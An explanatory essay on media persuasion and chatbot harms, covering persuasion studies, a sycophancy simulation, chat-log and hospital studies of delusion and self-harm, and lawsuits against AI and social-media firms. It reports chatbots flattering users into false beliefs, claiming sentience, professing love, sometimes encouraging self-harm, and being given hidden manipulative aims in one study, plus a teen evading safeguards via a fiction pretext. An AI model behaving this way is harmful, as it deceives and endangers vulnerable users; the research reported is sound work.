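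Cable news has had larger effects than campaign advertising. Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns well before others. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this in 2007 to compare otherwise similar towns. They found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. Most people in those towns did not watch it, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. Economists estimate it with a persuasion rate:

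persuasion rate = change in the vote ÷ (additional share of people exposed × share not already persuaded).

Suppose Fox News moved the vote by half a percentage point, one extra resident in ten watched it, and half of those viewers would have voted Republican anyway. The channel then persuaded 0.005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or 10 percent, of the viewers it could have persuaded. DellaVigna and Kaplan's own estimates ran from 3 to 28 percent, depending on how they measured the audience. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu later used the fact that people watch channels with lower numbers more often. In their 2017 study, an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of its channel number.

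A shift of half a point can decide an election. Floridians cast about six million votes in 2000, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537. If a third of those votes came from places with Fox News, a half-point shift there would be 10,000 votes. Coppock made the same point about his own results in Yale University's *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), saying that small effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election".

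An advertisement and a news channel probably differ in influence partly because viewers return to the channel repeatedly and partly because it gives them no reply from the other side. An advertisement lasts thirty seconds, and the other side buys one too. A regular viewer may spend an hour every evening for years with a channel whose editors choose which stories to cover and how to tell them. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid some regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. The viewers learned about events that Fox had barely covered, and some of their political attitudes changed. When the payments stopped, most went back to Fox, and the changes largely disappeared.

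Chatbots currently seem to have less political influence on the population than a partisan news channel has had, although this comparison relies on very different kinds of study. Someone who uses a chatbot daily is exposed to it as repeatedly as to a news channel, but only a small part of the conversation is about politics. One overt argument with a chatbot is far more persuasive than a single advertisement, but few people have such arguments unless they are paid to. Chatbots' influence could grow if people start getting most of their news through them, because the company that runs the chatbot would then choose the stories.

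### Hate radio in Rwanda

The most serious case of media influence that anyone has tried to measure is RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days, and an international tribunal later convicted two of the station's founders.

In 2014, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages with different radio reception. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so one village might receive RTLM clearly while a similar village nearby hardly received it at all. He compared how many people from each village local courts had prosecuted for taking part in the violence, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to the broadcasts. Reception in one village also increased militia violence in neighbouring ones, and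 he estimated that this indirect effect caused more of the militia violence than the direct effect did.

Scott Straus, a political scientist who had interviewed convicted perpetrators, had already argued in 2007 that radio could not explain most of the killing. Much of the country had poor reception, the timing of the violence did not follow the broadcasts closely, and the men he interviewed mostly said that neighbours and local leaders had recruited them face to face. In 2018 Gordon Danning criticised Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate because a map of reception shows where people could have listened, not whether they did. The method also assumes that, after controlling for factors like altitude and distance from towns, hills affected violence only through radio reception. That assumption is hard to confirm, because hills can also isolate a village from soldiers and militias.

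Straus's interviews can be reconciled with the 10 percent estimate. If the estimate is right, about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station, so most of those Straus met would have been correct to say that it had not recruited them. Statistically, there was only a 10 percent chance that any one perpetrator took part because of the radio. Nobody could have identified the 51,000 who did, and each of them may have killed or helped to kill.

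The indirect effects suggest that RTLM did more than change private opinions. People who hear a public broadcast know that their neighbours have heard it too, and that the people in power approve. Someone who already hates a minority may wait for that signal before acting. A chatbot in a private conversation can't provide it, because the user doesn't know what anybody else has heard, so chatbots, as people use them now, are a poor means of organising crowd violence. An operator who ran thousands of false accounts on a public network could come closer to providing that signal.

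### Strengthening a view and changing one

Most of these studies measure whether a message converts people, which is the hardest effect to achieve. A committed opponent has arguments ready, distrusts the source and usually has friends who agree with them. It is much easier to strengthen a view someone already holds. Mercier's example of Nazi radio fits this pattern, as do the extra petition signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues obtained mainly from existing supporters.

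Surveys are bad at detecting when a chatbot strengthens views people already hold. A person who already answers 5 on a five-point scale can't move any higher, even if a month of agreement turns them from a mild supporter into someone who gives up a job for the cause. Average opinion can also hide the effect. If a population is split evenly between two parties and a chatbot moves every user a tenth of a standard deviation towards the party they already prefer, the average doesn't change and the election may come out the same, but the gap between the two sides grows by a fifth of a standard deviation. The slant that the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT's answers points in that direction, though nobody has shown that it moves opinion by nearly this much.

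Opposing parties, newspapers and relatives usually challenge a person's political beliefs, which limits how much those beliefs are reinforced. A private belief often has no organised opposition. No campaign will spend money to tell Ruth that her husband's battery does not work, and after a few months of a chatbot's encouragement, she has stopped answering the one person who tried to tell her.

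## Can long private conversations lead a person into delusion or self-harm?

Nobody told Ruth's chatbot to convince her that the battery worked. But if a chatbot's replies are each chosen only to please the user, enough of them can leave that user certain of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

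### A chatbot with no aim of its own

The user in the model is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and thinks both equally likely. In the simulated world they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 percent chance that she says so.
2. The bot draws two news headlines, each either reassuring or alarming. One might be about a study of vaccines and autism, the other about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
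3. The bot tells her one headline.
4. She adjusts her belief.

If vaccines are safe, 40 percent of headlines are alarming. If they are dangerous, 60 percent are. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for adjusting a belief to new evidence, therefore tells her to do this whenever she hears an alarming headline:

new odds of danger = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = old odds × 1.5.

One alarming headline raises her confidence that there is danger from 50 to 60 percent, and a reassuring one lowers it back to 50. She reaches 99 percent after hearing twelve more alarming headlines than reassuring ones.

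An impartial bot picks one of its two headlines at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply says whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up. The sycophancy rate is the share of replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a measurement of 50 to 70 percent for leading models.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous. This happened in half of the conversations with a bot that was always sycophantic, but in fewer than one in a hundred with an impartial bot, where it took an unlucky run of headlines. Even a 10 percent rate of sycophancy produced this outcome significantly more often than no sycophancy. A bot that invented headlines at random, regardless of what the user said, misled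 users less often than the sycophantic one, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that of the false headlines.

The bot never tries to persuade her of anything, and in other runs it makes her equally sure of the truth. She reasons correctly from what she is told. Her only mistake is assuming that the bot picks headlines impartially, so calling her "ideal" is a slight overstatement.

### Selected truths and warnings

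If the company stops the bot from inventing anything, the bot can still choose between two true headlines. Each has a 40 percent chance of being alarming, so the chance that at least one is alarming is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 percent. A fully sycophantic bot can therefore confirm her fears in 64 percent of the rounds in which she voices them. Most users still learn the truth, because when she says that vaccines are safe, the bot can find a reassuring headline 84 percent of the time. But once she is more than about 71 percent sure of danger, she voices her fears so often that the next headline is more likely to alarm her than to reassure her. Three alarming headlines at the start are enough to take her past that point. In the simulations, truthful bots caused fewer spirals than bots that could invent things, but more than impartial ones.

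Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who has been warned that bots may flatter her. She doesn't know how much they do, so she estimates the bot's sycophancy as they talk. This made delusional spirals much rarer. The remaining danger came mainly from moderately sycophantic bots, because users soon recognize a bot that agrees with everything. Warned users were more vulnerable to sycophantic bots that stated only facts than to those that made things up, since a biased selection of facts is harder to spot. A rule that required both accuracy and a warning might therefore achieve less than the effect of each requirement alone would suggest.

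A user who has been warned about sycophancy has some mathematical protection. If she starts out thinking a false claim is as likely to be true as not, and correctly understands how sycophantic chatbots behave, she can become 99 percent sure of the claim in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Few real users understand chatbots that well. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

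A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates. The researchers picked numbers that seemed plausible, and their simulated user hears about vaccines only from the bot for 100 rounds. A single friend who read her headlines at random would slow the spiral and might stop it. She also isn't deluded in the psychiatric sense. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence, but she would change her mind if the bot's headlines changed. The model helps explain how someone could arrive at a wild belief, but not why some people then stop sleeping or hear voices.

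### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They found these people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They used a language model to search every message for 28 features they had defined, such as a user voicing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 percent of the 560 decisions the researchers checked by hand.

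The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21 percent of its messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. It expressed romantic love or close friendship to every user. In 37.5 percent of its messages it attached grand significance to the user or their ideas, telling one user that an insight was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

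Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic talk may keep people engaged. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to turn romantic, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the logs.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. When responding to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 17 percent of cases. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

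These people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, which matters because some of the features they counted are ordinary. For example, they found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbot's messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. Four-fifths of the conversations whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o, which may have talked in much the same way to millions of people who stayed well. Running the same search on those people's logs would show which features are warning signs.

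### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 900 million weekly users, each share equals 1.35 million people, although some belong to both groups.

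These figures, like OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania, do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. It would flag about 7 users in 10,000, 5 of them by mistake, giving an estimate of 0.07 percent when the true rate is 0.02 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that false positives are a problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

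Anthropic has published figures about conversations rather than users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. In 0.048 percent, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it. Claude more often contributed to the distortion by agreeing with the user than by making things up. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that somebody was stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

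We can only guess how many people this affects. If every user has 20 conversations a month and the severe ones are spread at random, about one user in 66 has a severe conversation each month. If the severe ones all belong to users whose every conversation is severe, the figure is one user in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. A developer that trains on such ratings will reward some of the behaviour it needs to remove.

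The numbers from hospital records are much smaller. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", including misspellings. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients, including 11 whose delusions might have worsened. Fortune (2026) reports that the same records contained 32 cases in which a chatbot had eased loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the 38 patients are only "the tip of the iceberg", because a case appears in the records only if someone wrote it down.

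Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 (0.013 percent) had psychosis that chatbot use had apparently worsened or set off. The researchers say that this figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, counted only when staff had noted a chatbot's role, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week, whatever had made them ill.

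Clinicians' impressions differ too. Vanderbilt began its search after seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that what emergency departments and clinics were seeing "seems very different". Severe cases occur, but the records so far do not suggest an epidemic. They are much less informative about people who, like Ruth in her first five months, hold a harmful false belief and never see a doctor.

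### Trials of companionship and dependence

Dependence is easier to study by experiment than psychosis, because it is more common and researchers can ethically risk causing a little of it. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of daily chatbot conversation for four weeks. Some typed and others used a voice mode, and some had to discuss personal matters. At the end, the people who had talked longest were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

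The kind of conversation, which was randomly assigned, had smaller and less consistent effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but if anything less dependent. In the five-day experiment on advice described earlier, participants also grew slightly more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking other people.

A chatbot could also have instructions to make people rely on it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, and gave some versions a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging emotional reliance or spending. These versions moved people's beliefs about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction, compared with 1.4 points for versions with no hidden aim. The 1.4-point shift is mildly reassuring about chatbots with no hidden aim, but each person had only one conversation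 of five to ten exchanges, and a spiral takes many more. The study also did not test whether anyone became dependent on the chatbot.

Companionship can also help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a purpose-built therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. The trials give little reason to think that a few weeks of ordinary use makes most people dependent, but they are too short, and their participants too healthy, to rule out serious dependence in a small minority.

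### Did the chatbot cause the illness, worsen it or give it a subject?

When a patient arrives in hospital talking about ChatGPT, the chatbot may have caused the illness, worsened one that had already begun, or merely been where the symptoms appeared. People have long incorporated new technology into their delusions. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. At Vanderbilt, the number of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use equaled the number whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

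The Vanderbilt researchers sorted their 28 patients in roughly this way. One patient fitted no category.

| Explanation | Patients at Vanderbilt | Expected effect on the population | Expected effect of a less flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It caused the illness | 3 | More people have a first psychotic episode | Fewer people fall ill |
| It worsened the illness | 18 | Similar numbers fall ill, but more severely or for longer | Similar numbers fall ill, but less severely |
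| The illness showed there | 6 | Only the subject of the delusions changes | No change in health |

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but this does not clearly support the first explanation. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication before, and a first episode often builds up for months before anyone diagnoses it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. So they may turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill, and then get worse because it agrees with them.

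*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how hard the explanations are to separate. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never been psychotic. After 36 hours awake on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left a digital version of himself. The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace him. During another sleepless night, she urged it to use "magical realism energy", and it told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to him. She recovered within a week on antipsychotic medication.

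Judging by the logs, the chatbot almost certainly helped to build this belief. But she was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She became psychotic again three months later, when she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep after a flight. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Sleep loss and the stimulant preceded both episodes, while the chatbot's flattery played a clear part only in the first.

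Other cases have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and total insomnia, and her doctors looked extensively for a physical cause.

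*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence cannot yet establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. That is fair by the standards of scientific proof, but in most of the known cases, by far the most likely explanation seems to be that the chatbot made an existing problem worse. Clinicians chose this explanation for 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients. In logs such as Ms. A's, the chatbot elaborates on the person's belief, and constant agreement could plausibly strengthen it. There is little evidence that a chatbot can make a previously healthy person psychotic. Worsening an existing problem is not necessarily less harmful, because someone whose strange idea would have passed can instead spend weeks in hospital or die.

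Researchers could learn more by comparing complete chat logs with dated records of sleep, drug use and symptoms. This would show whether the strange belief came before the heavy chatbot use, and whether the user or the chatbot introduced each new part of it. They would need to get the logs from companies and the records from hospitals, with the patient's consent.

National statistics could in theory show an increase in first episodes of psychosis, but not a small one. In a country with 1,500 first episodes in an ordinary year, the count typically varies by about 40 by chance, so 28 extra cases would not stand out. A company could learn more by giving a less flattering version of its chatbot to a random half of its users first and comparing hospital admissions between the two halves. If each half contained ten million people, and 25 in 100,000 had a first episode each year, each half would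 have about 2,500 cases, enough to detect a difference of around 6 percent. Fewer admissions among users of the less flattering version would show that flattery does harm. To tell whether flattery causes psychosis or worsens an existing condition, researchers would also have to check whether the people spared by the change had shown symptoms beforehand.

### Compared with a cult

Influence in prisons and cults was strongest where people were isolated, dependent, cut off from other information and afraid to leave. Long chatbot conversations can involve a weaker version of each condition, and users usually create it themselves, with the chatbot's encouragement.

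Isolation is the closest parallel to a recruiter's methods. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention narrowing to the chatbot among the less obvious harms of heavy use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with psychosis who responded poorly to medication and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. Torres cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. A recruiter had to be present to keep a newcomer's friends away, but a user who prefers the chatbot's company withdraws from his friends on his own. He may also have been withdrawing before he started using it.

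Some users become dependent on AI in a way that resembles followers' dependence on a cult leader. Sharma and colleagues found people who called Claude "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that they submitted. Such deference was rare, and some of it may have been role-play. It also falls far short of the physical dependence of the prisoners in China.

A chatbot can't control what else a user reads, but it can explain it away. In some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot did this when contrary evidence came up. A simulated user who hears only from the bot therefore exaggerates the real danger, because someone who brings every doubt to a chatbot still has other sources of information, even if she relies on the chatbot alone to interpret them.

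Users lose no money or friends by leaving a chatbot, yet some found it hard to leave. Participants in the chat-log study devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next, and feared that its makers would erase it. One decided to stay because a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Researchers could apply Zablocki's test by finding out how much they would have to pay users to give up a chatbot for a month.

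Unlike a cult, a single chatbot has no group behind it, and its user can find a dissenter, like the one in Asch's experiments, by asking almost anyone. There is usually no leader either. A cult leader supplies a doctrine and wants something in return, whereas in a typical delusional spiral the user supplies the doctrine and the chatbot elaborates it. That may be why cult members come to share one set of beliefs, while chatbot users develop different ones, about faster-than-light travel, dead relatives or a church of their own. Without a leader, nobody is watching a particular user and deciding how far to go or when to stop.

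A chatbot has no physical control over the user, so other people can step in more easily. The parents of Aquilina's 13-year-old patient took away her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. David Molko's parents had no such record to read when the Unification Church recruited him.

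## Can courts trace one person's injury to a company's design?

Thousands of messages on a phone are good evidence, but as of December 2026 no American jury appears to have used such a record to decide whether a chatbot injured its user. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which set out what claimants hope to prove. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then entitle the claimant to a remedy. A ruling that lets a suit proceed therefore doesn't prove those claims, and neither does a settlement, because a company can pay without admitting fault.

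| Case | Rulings | Verdict | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (chatbot) | Most claims could go ahead, May 2025 | None | Settled; dismissed in October 2026 |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (Instagram and YouTube) | Claims could go to trial, November 2025; verdict stands, June 2026 | $6 million for the claimant | Both companies appealed in July 2026 |
| R.K.C.'s suit (social media) | None on the facts | None | Settled with three companies; dropped against Meta without payment |
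| Two teenagers' suit (social media) | None on the facts | None | Settled with all four companies by November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Coordination, early 2026; lead lawyers, August 2026 | None | Pending in San Francisco |

### A defect in the app or an idea inside it

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where they play celebrities and fictional characters, including ones that users invent. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. According to the complaint, Sewell told a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character that he could come home to it, and the chatbot urged him to.

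The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which courts do protect. Conway thought this did not explain why words that a language model strings together are expression. She declined to hold at that stage that they were speech, but left the question open. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the defendants could have raised the defence again later with more evidence.

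Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". A federal appeals court had drawn the same line in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), after two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

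A chatbot conveys ideas, like an encyclopedia, but it is also a tool, like a compass. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages, and Conway reasoned that defects like this had made the harmful conversations possible. This reasoning works well for a child, because an age check might have kept a fourteen-year-old out. It doesn't help Ruth, who is seventy-one. She was hurt by reading, for months, that a useless battery was a great discovery, and every one of those sentences is an idea or an expression. Persuasion works through expressions, so Conway's distinction between defects and expressions excludes the most important part of Ruth's case.

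Ruth's lawyer would do better to challenge the model's tendency to agree than any one sentence. The company's training produced that tendency, and it doesn't depend on a particular idea, since the chatbot would have praised a theorem or a novel as readily as a battery. The company would answer that agreeing and disagreeing are both expression, and that a court demanding less agreement is telling a speaker what to say. *Garcia* ended before any court had to rule on this argument. The lawyer could also rely on negligence, which does not require the chatbot to be a product, although the company could raise the same speech defence.

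### The case against Instagram and YouTube

The closest thing to a full test was a lawsuit over social media. Kaley, a twenty-year-old from Chico, California, identified in court papers as K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She said the two apps had addicted her and worsened her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the remaining defendants.

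Her lawyers first had to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. They argued that the design had harmed her, regardless of what the posts contained. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) lists the features they blamed: endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplaying videos, and beauty filters. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the Section 230 and free speech defences in November 2025, which let the case reach a jury (Ravia and Hammer, *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*, 2026). Jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos.

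The companies pointed to Kaley's medical records, which described emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that she had averaged about a minute a day on its endlessly scrolling short videos. But *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) notes that she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps had caused her troubles. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as more than a remote or trivial contribution. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it.

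In March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found for Kaley by ten votes to two, one more than the nine votes needed in a California civil trial. The jury awarded $3 million to compensate her and $3 million to punish the companies. Meta owes 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google owes 30 percent, or $1.8 million.

Both companies asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside, but she refused. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm on Kaley's side, says in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that Kuhl also upheld the punitive damages because the evidence showed that Meta had consciously disregarded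 its young users' safety. Much of that evidence came from Meta's own files. According to one internal memo, eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was thirteen.

Kuhl only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict. The appeal judges will decide the legal questions afresh, and they may doubt that design and content can be separated so neatly. An endless feed would not addict anyone without content they wanted to see. The argument is more plausible if it means that the particular videos did not matter, because Kaley would probably have kept scrolling if hers had been replaced with others that were equally entertaining.

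If the replies Ruth received had been equally friendly and fluent but had expressed doubt about the battery, she would probably have kept her $60,000. Kaley's argument therefore suits a user who could not stop talking to a chatbot much better than one who came to believe something false. Someone who lost sleep, friends and a job to eighteen-hour conversations could make almost the same argument.

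### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, offered to help with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

More suits followed, and at the end of January 2026 a judge in San Francisco joined the suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. This California procedure brings similar cases from different counties before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each claimant keeps a separate claim and must prove its cause and loss. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen suits and an objection from one claimant's lawyer, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates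 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve. They include *Raine* and, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the suit by Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery.

The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to hurt themselves. The suits arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the claimants. This helps the claimants because experts can study one model's training and behaviour and use the results in every case, although those results won't show what the model did to any particular person.

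The rulings so far mostly concern procedure. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the claimants and a steering committee of six. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe four suits that individuals filed in October and that their lawyers expect to join the same proceeding.

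In a separate Californian case, a woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May. The emergency order did not decide what ChatGPT had caused, but it showed that a court can act on a danger to one known person before the most serious harm occurs, which a claim for damages cannot do.

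### Illness, choice and misuse

In most of these cases the company can argue that the user was already ill. That defence failed against Kaley, who claimed that Instagram and YouTube had made her troubles worse. Chatbot claimants can likewise argue that the product worsened an existing illness, which fits the hospital evidence from Vanderbilt. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit in which the illness is part of the accusation. The man says that he told ChatGPT about his intense delusions and that it drove him deeper into them. If the logs support his account, OpenAI's system had received warning signs of his illness.

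Prior illness still reduces the damages a claimant can recover. A defendant who makes an existing condition worse generally pays only for the worsening. If Ruth's grief would have put her in hospital for one week anyway, and the chatbot made it three, the company owes her for the extra two. Somebody has to estimate how long she would have stayed without the chatbot, and a transcript gives little help with that.

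The company can also blame the user's decision, though this is harder when the user was a child or in crisis. Its argument is stronger when someone other than the injured person made the decision. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Whether it could have known depends partly on his messages, so a court can hardly decide that before seeing them. The duty to warn is a question of law, and judges are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. Kahn's order was easier to reach because the woman in danger had already told OpenAI who was threatening her.

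OpenAI has argued misuse in its defence against the Raines' suit. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A manufacturer is generally not liable for misuse that it could not foresee. But a teenager claiming to be writing a story is about the most foreseeable misuse of a chatbot, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested this workaround. The 100 referrals show that the safeguard worked repeatedly, but also that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

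### Whose words are they?

Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating information counts as its provider. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its maker seems at least partly responsible for them. The company could argue that the text derives from other people's writing and from the user's prompts. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it composes a claim about the user, such as telling a widow she has a gift for engineering.

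Stan wrote in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (June 2026) that courts had rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. *Garcia* does not support that claim, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the suit. Kuhl did reject the defence, but in a case about feeds of other people's videos. Kaley's jury had to ignore content because users had created it. If the defence fails for chatbots, a jury could read the chatbot's replies and judge whether a careful company would have let its product write them.

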